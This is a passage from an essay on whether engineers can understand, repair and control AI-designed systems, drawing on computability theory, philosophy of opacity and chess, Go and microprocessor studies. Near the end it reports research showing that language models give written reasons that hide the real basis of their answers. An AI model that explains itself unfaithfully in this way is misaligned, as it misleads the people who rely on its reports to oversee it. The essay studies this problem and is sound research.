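The three methods work better together. In control engineering, a *simplex architecture* has a complicated controller run the plant while a simple monitor checks that the plant stays within safe limits. If the plant gets too close to a limit, the monitor switches to a simple controller that engineers understand and have verified. This lets them test the complicated controller in real use at much lower risk. But they have to specify the limits correctly, and the simple controller has to be able to recover the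 plant from any state in which it might take over.

The table shows what each method contributes to the acts that make up taking back control of the grid.

| Act | Tests | Proofs | Simpler system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Rehearsals show whether operators can disconnect the controller safely | Can establish that a shutdown procedure always ends in a safe state | Takes over, so the power stays on |
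| Operate | Limit the likely failure rate in familiar conditions | Rule out specified failures, if the model is right | Lets people run the grid, usually with less capacity |
| Repair | Show when the fault appears and whether a fix worked | Show which requirement the controller breaks | Gives engineers time to find the fault |
| Modify | Reveal some of the faults in the changed version | Cover the new version, if someone can produce new proofs | Offers a design that engineers know how to change |
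| Replace | Compare the new controller with the old one | Show that the new controller meets the specification | Serves as the replacement |

Repairing a design fault is still the hardest of these to do without understanding. The air traffic failure was an easy case, because people had written the software. NATS's engineers knew both systems involved, but they could not work out why one of them shut down every time they reconnected it. A queue in the other system kept sending it the same flight plan. After about four hours they called the manufacturer, whose engineers understood how the two systems interacted and found a solution in roughly 30 minutes. If an AI had written both systems, NATS might have had nobody to call. It could have asked another AI model to find the fault and used tests and proofs to check the repair. If that failed, and 60 plans an hour were not enough, its engineers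 would have had to learn how the systems worked while aircraft waited.

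## Theoretical limits on what people can understand

When tests, proofs and simpler replacements are not enough, people have to learn how a system works. Premise 3 is that they cannot do this for AI-designed systems, or not in time. Philosophers disagree about whether there are things people could never understand, and several mathematical theorems seem at first to prove that there are.

### People as universal explainers

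The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, argues that people can understand anything that has an explanation. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he responds to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond the human brain, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. He replies that if the brain is too slow or has too little memory, people can make up for it with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. If no amount of speed or memory would help, Deutsch thinks Rees is claiming that the world cannot be explained, which he compares to an appeal to the supernatural. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes the passage.

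Deutsch's argument relies on the universality of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple machine that, with enough time and memory, can carry out any calculation that any other computer can. Harris (2016), in *Surviving the Cosmos*, asked Deutsch why teaching people might not be as hard for a superintelligent alien as teaching chickens is for people. Deutsch replied that explanations are information, and that physical objects can process information only by computation. The alien's brain could be faster than a human one or have more memory, but it could not compute anything that a human brain couldn't, given enough time and memory. If the alien's explanation took up a terabyte and a human brain held only 100 gigabytes, people could in principle enlarge their brains.

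One objection is that no real brain is universal, because Turing's machine has unlimited memory and a brain does not. If a concept is too large for anyone to hold in mind, limited memory also limits which ideas people can have. Deutsch would overcome this limit by adding memory, but *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) argues that a radically enlarged brain would be a different kind of intelligence, so its abilities would not show what people can understand.

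Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* objects that evolution shaped human brains to reproduce, not to understand black holes. Physicists adopted quantum mechanics because it predicts experimental results extremely well, although most cannot make sense of it. Deutsch thinks it makes perfect sense if there are many universes, but few other physicists find that explanation compelling.

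A third difficulty is that people can carry out a computation without understanding it. One commenter on the passage about Rees points out that a kindergartner could learn every operation of Boolean logic without knowing what the operations were for. Notes on paper help a scientist because the important results end up in the scientist's head, where they can lead to further ideas. Someone who worked through an AI-designed program by hand, one instruction at a time, would get the right output but might learn nothing else.

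Deutsch accepts this distinction. In *The Deutsch Files II* (Naval, 2024), he describes dominoes arranged to test whether a number is prime. A person could follow every domino, correctly predict that a particular one will never fall, and still not know that it stays up because the number is prime.

### Cognitive closure

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn calls a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to understand that theory. Monkeys, for example, are presumably closed to the theory of electrons. Human minds also evolved, with their own strengths and blind spots, so McGinn sees no reason to expect that they can understand everything.

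He imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived. This mind could never conceive of atoms, so it could never explain anything that atoms explain, though it might notice that something needed explaining. The physical world would always be mysterious to it, even though nothing supernatural was involved. This is a good answer to Deutsch's charge, because a thing can have a natural explanation that some minds cannot reach.

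McGinn thinks people cannot understand how the brain produces consciousness. People know their experiences through introspection, but introspection does not show them how those experiences depend on the brain, and he argues that studying the brain will not reveal the link either.

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, object that McGinn confuses being unable to find a true theory with being unable to make intuitive sense of it. Physicists can use the equations of quantum mechanics to describe particles accurately while finding the theory baffling. McGinn's evidence is mostly about bafflement, so it shows at most that people would not find the true theory of consciousness intuitive. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, adds that McGinn offers an intuition rather than an argument, and that the intuition fits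 poorly with intellectual history. McGinn himself gives the example of John Locke, who thought in the seventeenth century that the true science of matter would always be beyond people, and he concedes that Locke now looks wrong.

Understanding an AI-designed system here means being able to explain it, predict its behaviour and repair it, so an engineer can understand a circuit that never stops seeming strange. McGinn's argument about consciousness also applies poorly to machines, because people already have concepts for transistors and program instructions, while nobody knows what concepts a theory of consciousness would need. An explanation of a large design might still need some intermediate concept that no human could form. Nobody has found a clear example, and it would be hard to tell a concept that people can never form from one they have not formed yet.

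### Understanding within months

Suppose a power company has six months to understand its grid controller before a large wind farm connects. Even if Deutsch is right, his argument guarantees only that the company could understand the controller with a finite amount of time and memory, and that could take longer than six months. A processor can carry out a billion simple steps in a second. A person doing one step a second, without sleeping, would need almost 32 years to do the same.

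The company can use computers to go faster, but that may not be enough, as the dominoes show. Faster computing improves predictions, but an explanation needs a new idea, and Deutsch insists that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. He says there are arrangements of dominoes for which "nobody will know for the next 10,000 years" why a particular one stays standing. The leading defence of unlimited human understanding is therefore compatible with the time-limited version of the strong form.

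The philosopher Paul Humphreys criticises arguments about what people could do in principle. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), he points out that a prediction has to arrive before the event, so a weather model that takes far too long to run is useless for forecasting. An explanation of the grid controller that arrives after the blackout is more useful than a late forecast because it may help to prevent the next one, but it does not help the people who needed it before the blackout.

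What matters for premise 3 is therefore how long the explanations of AI-designed systems are, and how hard they are to find.

### Patterns with no short description

A good explanation is usually much shorter than the facts it covers. Newton's law of gravity, for example, takes one line and helps explain a table of planetary positions that fills a book. Mathematicians make this idea precise by writing the facts as a string of bits and asking for the shortest program that prints it.

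Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, and simple counting proves it. There are 2<sup>n</sup> strings of n bits. The number of programs that are at least k bits shorter is at most

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2<sup>n−k</sup> = 2<sup>n−k+1</sup> − 1.

Each program prints at most one string, so the share of strings that anyone can shorten by k or more bits is less than

2<sup>n−k+1</sup> ÷ 2<sup>n</sup> = 1 ÷ 2<sup>k−1</sup>.

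For k = 10, this is fewer than 1 string in 512. The layout of one of the larger Princeton radio chips is a string of 625 bits, so fewer than 1 in 512 of the possible layouts can be described in 615 bits or fewer. For k = 100, the share is below 1 in 6 × 10<sup>29</sup>.

People can understand a thing without having a short description of it, so most designs could lack short descriptions and still have explanations. For example, a locksmith may cut the notches of a door key to random depths. The notches then have no deeper pattern that the locksmith could miss, and no description of them is much shorter than a list of their depths. The locksmith can still explain how the key works, predict what filing down one notch would do, and make another key.

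Engineers also do not choose designs at random from all the possible ones. When a computer finds a design by search, the engineers already have a description of it in the search program, the goal, and the random seed, which is the number that starts the random-number generator. Running the program again with the same goal and seed produces the same design. If the program takes up 100 kilobytes and the design file one gigabyte, the description is about 10,000 times shorter than the design.

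This reply works only for large designs. Thompson's circuit takes 1,800 bits to describe, which is probably fewer than the program that found it. His program also scored its circuits on a real chip, so repeating the search exactly would require the same chip in the same conditions. If a language model produced the design, the model is part of the description and may be a terabyte or more, though the same model can be used to describe millions of designs.

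### Short descriptions that explain nothing

An engineer who receives the search program, goal and seed that produced a design learns almost nothing about why it works. Charles Bennett's 1988 concept of *logical depth* helps explain this. An object's logical depth is roughly the time a computer needs to produce it from a description close to the shortest possible.

A million zeros are shallow, because a very short program prints them quickly. A million coin tosses are also shallow, because their shortest description is little more than a list of the results, which the computer only has to copy out. An endgame tablebase, a complete table of best play for chess positions with few pieces, appears to be much deeper. The rules of chess and an instruction to work backwards from checkmate describe the whole table, but a computer takes a long time to fill it in.

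*What increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012) explains that, under Bennett's definition of depth, a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast process that uses chance can do so only with low probability. An engineer who has only the short description of a deep design therefore has no quick way to produce the design from it.

Some descriptions are even shorter and less informative. Anyone with a simulator could describe a radio chip as "the first layout, in numerical order, that meets the target". This identifies one layout exactly, but finding it could take up to 10<sup>188</sup> simulations on the largest Princeton grid. Similarly, "the shortest Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis" identifies a proof but contains none of its ideas.

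A deep design may still have an explanation, because depth measures the computing needed to produce an object, and the engineer already has the finished design. The human heart evolved over a very long time, but Harvey could explain the circulation without repeating that evolution. An explanation can also leave out most of the details. Thompson found that only 32 cells of his circuit mattered, and a radio chip may contain pixels that make no difference. The search's own description is of little use to an engineer, but another description may be both short and informative.

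### Long proofs with short versions

If an AI system wrote a billion-line proof that a chip works correctly, people might still be able to understand the reason, because a much shorter proof might exist in a stronger logical system. Kurt Gödel announced a theorem in 1936 showing that some statements have only extremely long proofs in one logical system but short proofs in a stronger one. For every function f that a computer can calculate, there are statements whose shortest proof in the stronger system has length L and whose shortest proof in the weaker one is longer than f(L).

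An example shows how this can happen. Take a consistent system S that can express ordinary arithmetic, and consider this sentence:

*This sentence has no proof in S with fewer than 10<sup>100</sup> symbols.*

1. Suppose it did have such a short proof. S could then prove the sentence, and could also prove it false by exhibiting the short proof. S would contradict itself, so there is no short proof and the sentence is true.
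2. S can prove the sentence by checking every possible proof with fewer than 10<sup>100</sup> symbols and finding that none works. That proof is far too long for anyone to write down.
3. A stronger system that includes the assumption "S is consistent" can simply repeat the argument in step 1, which takes about a page.

Logicians constructed such sentences deliberately. Harvey Friedman later found more natural examples about branching diagrams, but engineers are unlikely to encounter any of them when they verify a controller. Shorter proofs are more likely to come from better arguments within the same system. In November 2026, Sernau's group published a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis less than a two-hundredth as long as Alpöge's, which was also in Lean.

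In any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic, some short statements have only enormously long proofs. If we could calculate a limit on the length of the shortest proof for any provable statement of a given length, a computer could determine whether a statement had a proof by checking every candidate up to that limit. Alonzo Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no computer can do this for every statement. Some provable statements therefore have only proofs too long for anyone to read in a given system, but the result does not show whether statements about useful machines are among them.

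### Predicting what programs do

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will ever print the number 7. His result, known as Rice's theorem, applies to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

To see why, suppose someone had a perfect test for whether a program prints 7. They could take any program, suppress its output, and add an instruction to print 7 when it finishes. The altered program would print 7 only if the original one finished. They could therefore use the test to find out whether any program ever finishes, which Turing proved no algorithm can do.

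Rice's theorem concerns methods that must work for every possible program, but a company needs to understand only the programs it uses. The theorem did not prevent Claude from proving that 239 test programs could not crash, because no single method had to work for all programs. Buyers can also refuse any program without a proof. The theorem applies equally to programs written by people, so it gives no reason to think that AI-designed programs are harder to understand.

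The theorem does not apply to a device with a fixed amount of memory, because someone could in principle check every state the device can be in. In practice, there are often too many states to check one by one. A controller with only 300 bits of memory has 2<sup>300</sup>, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, possible states. To check such a device, engineers need a design with enough structure to let them rule out whole groups of states at once.

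The physicist Stephen Wolfram has argued since the 1980s that many processes are *computationally irreducible*, meaning that nobody can find out what they will do much faster than by carrying out every step. By contrast, astronomers can calculate an eclipse a century from now without working through every day in between. Irreducible processes exist, but Wolfram's claim that they are very common is a conjecture, which he supports largely with computer experiments.

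Beisbart (2021) observes in *Opacity thought through* that people can struggle to understand the outcomes of even very simple rules, such as those of the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. Each square on a grid is either live or dead. A live square stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead one comes alive if exactly three are. No algorithm can decide for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out. Yet some patterns are easy to predict. A "glider" is a group of five live squares that moves one square diagonally every four steps, so after 4,000 steps it will be 1,000 squares further along if nothing gets in its way.

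A useful design has to be predictable in at least one respect, because people use it to do a particular job. A correct sorting program always returns a sorted list, however tangled its steps. But it may be much harder to predict what the program will do after a part fails or an engineer changes something, and understanding, as defined here, requires that prediction. People may not need a shortcut for predicting this if they can simulate the altered system quickly and accurately. Engineers can do this for the radio chips but could not do it for Thompson's circuit.

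### Epistemic opacity

Humphreys calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the steps that matter for justifying the result. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. A friend's calculation is opaque in the ordinary sense until someone reads it. Humphreys thinks most computer simulations are essentially opaque, because no person or group could examine every step. He concludes that a theory of scientific knowledge can no longer consider only human abilities.

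Humphreys was responding to Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who had argued that simulations raise few, if any, new philosophical problems. They suggested that mathematicians might one day find exact solutions to equations that scientists can now solve only by simulation. Humphreys answered that the opacity would then disappear. If so, at least some opacity is due to the current state of mathematics and not to human nature. According to Beisbart, Newman has argued that programmers can avoid opacity by constructing their software well.

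Beisbart finds it unclear what Humphreys counts as a relevant element. If an element is the state of a simulated climate at one point in time, there may be few enough for a scientist to know them all. If every addition in the computation counts as an element, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one matters.

In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) avoid this problem by calling a process opaque if a person cannot survey every step of its justification. Tymoczko had complained that the proof of the four-colour theorem could not be surveyed in this way. Durán and Formanek think scientists can still trust an opaque simulation if they have good reason to think the method is reliable, and Durán has since extended this view to machine learning.

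Beisbart argues that being able to survey every step of a simulation is not enough to understand it. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows every calculation in a simulation and has checked them all. She may still not see how the calculations are connected, or be able to work out what would have happened if one of them had been different. By the definition used here, she would then have verified the simulation without understanding it.

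Beisbart also gives the real example of a British climate model, which predicted that the average sea level would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Scientists can explain this prediction by citing the model's starting state, its equations, and the evidence that the program solves them correctly. But they would find it extremely hard to infer how the figure would change if the model treated clouds differently. Beisbart therefore defines a method as opaque to the extent that people have difficulty knowing and understanding why its outcomes arise. San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* also argues that opacity comes in degrees.

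An opaque design process, such as the search that produced the Princeton radio chips, does not necessarily produce an opaque design. Opacity is more of a problem when the design is a large running computation. Koskinen regards many AI applications in science as essentially opaque because their computations are too fast and complex for people to fully understand how they reach their results. A grid controller that is a large neural network would be opaque for the same reason. A controller that follows a short rule, like the one AlphaEvolve found for Google's data centres, could make just as many decisions and still be easy to explain.

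### What theory leaves to experiment

The theorems are about all strings, all programs or all provable statements. Useful designs are a tiny, unusual minority of these, so the theorems cannot show whether useful designs tend to have explanations short enough for people to learn. Either is plausible. A design that works in many different conditions probably exploits some regularity in the world, and people may be able to discover it, as they did with the microwave filter. But a search that rewards only performance may produce a design that relies on thousands of small interactions with no common principle.

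Researchers could test the strong form by giving engineers a fixed amount of time to study a varied sample of AI-designed systems, then asking them to predict the effects of changes they had not seen. If the share of correct predictions stayed high as the designs grew, the strong form would look much less likely. If the share fell sharply beyond a certain size, even when engineers had much more time, the strong form would have its first direct support.

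Researchers could also test whether the programs that produce designs can favour ones that people are able to understand. A search could maximise

performance − λ × difficulty,

where λ sets how much performance the customer will give up for an easier design. Measuring difficulty is the hard part. Length is a poor measure, because the rules of the Game of Life fit into two sentences. The time people need to learn to predict changes would be better, but a search may test thousands of designs and cannot wait for people to study each one. It would need a quick estimate of difficulty, and might then find designs that merely look easy according to that estimate. Researchers would have to keep checking the winning designs with real engineers. They could then raise λ in small steps and measure how much performance each gain in understanding costs.

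## Experiments on learning what a machine found first

Nobody has yet given engineers a varied sample of AI-designed systems and measured how many they come to understand. The nearest substitute is research on games, which began in the 1980s. In a game, researchers can be sure that the machine's answer is right and can score what a person has learned from it.

### Chess endgames

To build an endgame tablebase for a particular set of pieces, a computer works backwards from checkmate:

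1. It lists every arrangement of the pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
2. It marks each checkmate as lost for the player to move.
3. It marks a position as won if the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent.
4. It marks a position as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until nothing changes. The unmarked positions are draws.

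Chess endgame tables now cover every ending with up to seven pieces, more than 400 trillion positions. A player who consults them never makes a mistake in these endings, but they don't explain why a move is right. Much of what they contain is expertise that people never held. They are a fair test of premise 3 because the answers never change and people have had decades to study some of them.

Some of this knowledge looks very hard to learn. In 1991 a computer found a chess position in which one side needs more than 200 moves to win. The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé thought a grandmaster understood those moves no better than a beginner did.

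The best-known attempt to learn from a tablebase concerned a simpler ending, two bishops against a knight. Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz had published a defensive set-up for the knight in 1851, and players generally believed that it led to a draw. In 1983 the computer scientist Ken Thompson computed the whole ending and found that the bishops nearly always win, although it can take them 66 moves. Players now knew that they had been wrong about the ending, but they still did not know how to win it.

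John Roycroft, a British expert on endgames, tried to master the ending from Thompson's database and described the attempt in *Expert against Oracle* (1988). He could look up the best move in any position, but not the plan behind it. After long study he still could not win reliably against the database's defence. His failure is striking given his expertise and strong motivation, though he was only one learner and had no teacher.

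The grandmaster John Nunn, who has a doctorate in mathematics, got further. *Chess Endgames and Neural Networks* (Haworth and Velliste, 1998) describes three books in which Nunn analysed more than twenty endings from Thompson's databases. He corrected published theory and picked out positions that illustrate a general idea. Readers could then play these endings better, though not perfectly. Nunn was confident that people would go on explaining endings "in more human friendly terms".

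Nunn's books support the weak form of the argument, since people could acquire much of this knowledge once an expert had extracted it. But extracting it was slow. There are 145 endings with three to five pieces, and although many are trivial, the number grows quickly with each extra piece.

### The human window

The ending of king and pawn against king shows what an expert has to extract. According to Haworth and Velliste, there are 81,650 legal positions with White to move, and White wins 76.5 percent of them. By symmetry the table needs to cover only the 24 squares a pawn can occupy on one half of the board. One bit per position is enough to record whether White wins, so the table takes up

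2 × 64 × 64 × 24 = 196,608 bits,

or about 24 kilobytes. This is tiny for a computer but far too much for a person to memorise. A program could instead start from the rules and search ahead, but the longest win takes 37 half-moves before the pawn promotes, and nobody can calculate that far through every possible reply.

Players use a few ideas instead. For example, if White's pawn is on e4, White wins if the king reaches d6, e6 or f6, no matter whose move it is, as long as the pawn is safe. A beginner can learn this in a minute and, with small changes, apply it to pawns on other squares.

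The AI pioneer Donald Michie used the term *human window* for the region between the table and the search, where people can both remember a method and carry it out in their heads. His concern extended beyond chess, and in a 1983 report he and Danny Kopec warned of the dangers of machines whose representations do not match human concepts.

Written rules can also be incomplete or hard to understand. Programmers who tried to write a complete set for the chess ending of king and pawn against king kept finding positions it didn't cover, however many rules they added. Around 1980 Ross Quinlan had a program derive decision trees for endings with a rook against a knight. The trees were fast and accurate, but chess experts could make little sense of them. Alen Shapiro, who worked with Michie, got more readable results by having an expert divide the problem into named parts before the program learned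 a small tree for each.

Matej Guid, Martin Možina, Aleksander Sadikov and Ivan Bratko developed this kind of cooperation in *Deriving Concepts and Strategies from Chess Tablebases* (2010). They chose the ending of king, bishop and knight against a lone king, which can be won in at most 33 moves but is notoriously difficult. In 2013 Anna Ushenina, then the women's world champion, failed to win it in a tournament game.

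Their program pursued goals that a chess expert had suggested, such as keeping the enemy king out of the wrong corner, and searched only a few moves ahead for a way to achieve each one. When it played much worse than the tablebase, the program showed the position to the expert, who explained what a good player would try to do there. The program then looked for positions where that advice failed, and the expert refined it. The result was an ordered list of goals that a student can follow by aiming for the highest one within reach.

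Chess teachers judged the list suitable for lessons. Their judgment is weaker evidence than students' results would have been, but the procedure deals with the difficulty Roycroft faced. The program found the few positions where an explanation was missing, and the expert had to explain only those rather than the whole tablebase.

### When rules help and when they harm

Michie proposed in 1988 that the most demanding kind of machine learning should be able to teach people. A program would meet this standard if people who studied what it had learned performed better than people who studied only the original data. No one properly tested whether a program could do this until thirty years later.

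In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), Stephen Muggleton, Ute Schmid and colleagues tested whether people could use a rule that a machine had found. They disguised a family-tree relation as a rule of a fictional chemistry so that participants could not draw on their knowledge of families. Participants could not work out the rule from examples, but they applied it correctly to new cases after receiving it from a program that learns logical rules. Some knowledge is therefore easy for people to use even when they struggle to find it themselves. However, the rule was very short, and applying it correctly requires less than understanding a system does.

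Lun Ai, Muggleton and colleagues found in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2021) that a correct explanation can make people worse at a task. Participants learned simple two-player games, and some were given rules that a program had derived. The researchers proposed that a rule helps only if it is simple enough for a person to take in and applying it takes less mental work than solving the problem without it. People given rules that met both conditions did better than people who taught themselves, while those given rules that failed the conditions did significantly worse.

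A manual for an AI-designed system could fail in the same way. Even if every sentence in it were true, an engineer in a hurry could do worse by following it than by reasoning from general knowledge.

### Teaching grandmasters

In these experiments the machine's knowledge was already a table or a set of rules. A neural network's knowledge is spread over millions of numbers, so it has to be extracted before people can learn it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to do this with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself.

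AlphaZero considers many possible continuations of a game and prefers one. The researchers recorded the network's internal activity, a long list of numbers z, at each step t of the preferred line (+) and of a rejected line (−). They then looked for a list of weights v, most of them zero, such that

v · z<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ v · z<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup>

at every step. The product on each side measures how strongly the activity matches v. If the match is stronger all along the preferred line, v may represent an idea that led AlphaZero to choose that line. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

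Most of the candidates were useless, so the researchers filtered them twice. They first tested whether another machine could learn each idea. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions illustrating the idea, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This filter eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. The second filter kept only ideas that the researchers could reconstruct better from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games. It removed 27.1 percent of the remainder, leaving about 17 of every thousand original candidates.

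Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to learn some of the surviving ideas. Each solved four puzzles for each of three or four ideas. They then saw AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, without any explanation in words, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same ideas.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
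| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, provoking Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreats it to e3. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king, which makes up for the time the detour seems to waste. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if Black had not advanced the pawn.

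The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 ideas, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per idea. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but their counts seem to imply at least 0.3. With the larger error, the gain would probably still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin.

The researchers present the study as a proof of concept, and its design leaves open other explanations for the grandmasters' improvement. No comparison group solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so the second set may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have just learned to look for strange moves, a possibility the researchers raise themselves. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with the machine. The researchers did not test whether the grandmasters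 still knew the ideas a month later.

The filters let through only ideas that another machine had already learned, so the grandmasters' success does not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could acquire. The 97.6 percent rejection rate does not measure how much of it is unteachable either, because many of the rejected candidates were probably familiar ideas or applied to only one position.

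By the definition used here, the grandmasters gained some ability to predict, but it is unclear whether they gained any ability to explain. Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be obvious what the puzzles illustrating one idea have in common. They expect that some new ideas will need new words.

How much a chess network's concepts overlap with human ones seems to vary. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers found many human chess concepts in the program's network, although it was not trained on human games. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent in the deeper ones. A teacher may be able to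 start explaining such a network's moves with familiar concepts, but may not have enough of them to complete the explanation.

### Go after AlphaGo

Go players have been learning from machines on a much larger scale. AlphaGo, another Google DeepMind program, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in 2017. Ke Jie said afterwards that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go", as *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts.

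In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues compared 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021 with the moves a strong Go program would have chosen. The quality of human play had changed little for decades, then rose after programs overtook people. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and these tended to be better than earlier novel moves.

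*Computers and chess masters* describes two other studies that help to show why. In one, the quality of moves stayed roughly level until a free program became available in 2017. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at a gain of two points in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones. In the other study, Korean players doing military service, who therefore had no access to such programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers did. This makes it much more likely that the programs caused the improvement.

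The timing also suggests that studying a program's games was not enough to improve people's play. AlphaGo's games against Lee were available to anyone from 2016, but play improved only when people could enter their own positions into a program and try alternatives. Roycroft could do that too, but Go programs also estimate each player's chance of winning after every move, so a player can see how serious a mistake is and where a plan starts to go wrong.

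Players can make better moves without understanding the game better, because they can memorise a program's openings. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that human moves have matched those of AlphaGo-like programs far more often since 2017, and suggests that people may be copying machine solutions and passing them on. The rise in novel moves only partly answers this concern, since a player may have used a program at home to find a move that is new to tournament play. Shin's data do not show how much of the improvement came from copying and how much from understanding.

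A large gap also remains. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, which follows human play up to 2024, puts the rating of AlphaGo Zero, a later version, at 5,185, while no person has ever exceeded 3,900. On this scale a player rated 1,285 points lower can expect to win a fraction

1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>1285/400</sup>) ≈ 0.0006

of games, or about one in 1,600. People have learned something from the machines without coming close to knowing what they know.

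In one case, a person learned enough from one program to beat another. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), by Tony Wang and colleagues, describes a program trained to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The program won by slowly surrounding one of KataGo's groups with a large loop of stones while distracting it with moves elsewhere. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and member of the team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. Because he was already a good player, he needed to learn only one new idea, which would not have been enough for a beginner.

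### A processor without a manual

These learners all had a machine that could show them good moves, but an engineer with an unexplained chip may have only the chip. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested what people can recover in that situation by studying a chip that engineers already understood, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I. They applied standard methods for studying brains to a complete wiring diagram of its 3,510 transistors and to a simulation of the chip running the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

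The researchers first disabled the transistors one at a time. In 1,560 cases none of the games would start, and in 186 cases exactly one game would not start. These transistors perform simple functions, such as adding two bits, which one game happened to need while starting up and another did not. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that a transistor is specific to Donkey Kong because only that game fails without it.

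The other methods were also misleading or shallow. The activity of a few transistors was closely related to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but none of the examples Jonas and Kording show directly affected it. A statistical test of how regions influence each other found some real connections, but missed the obvious influence of one unit on the registers. The most successful method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some of which matched the processor's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. But someone who didn't already know about those signals would have struggled to recognise them.

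The simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second, and Jonas and Kording conclude that even unlimited data would not have been enough. As with the fictional chemistry, the explanation they were looking for was much harder to find than to learn. It takes only a paragraph, and computer science students learn it routinely. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, sends numbers to a unit that does arithmetic, stores the result, and starts again.

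Jonas and Kording's experiment was not a serious attempt to reverse-engineer the chip, and engineers would have better methods. Engineers could observe the chip running a short program that only adds numbers, whereas Jonas and Kording observed it only while it was loading games. Jonas and Kording write that such controlled experiments would have helped, as would better theories and analysis that looks for parts within parts. A theory helps because someone who knows that processors contain adders can look for one. Thompson and Layzell had no such theory for the evolved circuit, but they still came to understand most of it by using controlled pulses and a record of its ancestors. Understanding an AI-designed chip with an unfamiliar architecture would probably take similar patience.

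### Explanations written by AI

If people struggle to find an explanation themselves, they could ask a language model, which can write a fluent account of any system in seconds. But fluency makes a poor explanation harder to spot. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people make decisions with advice from an AI. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was right.

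A model's account of its own reasons can be false. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models then began to favour (A) on new questions, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern and gave other reasons instead. These were early models, but a newer model's explanation of its design could have the same fault, because the model may choose a feature for one reason and then give a different, plausible one.

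Readers can check an explanation by using it to predict something. Yanda Chen and colleagues tried this in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). They had people read a model's explanation of one answer, predict its answers to related questions, and compare the predictions with what the model did. Many predictions were wrong, and explanations that people found more plausible did not lead to better predictions.

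This check is easier to apply to a design than to a model's reasoning, because engineers can test the design directly. Suppose an AI model explains that the grid controller started a gas-fired power station on a windy afternoon because the wind was forecast to drop. Engineers can give a copy of the controller the same data with a forecast of steady wind. If the copy still starts the power station, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. Engineers can run this test without knowing why the model gave that explanation. The best tests are those for which two plausible explanations predict different results.

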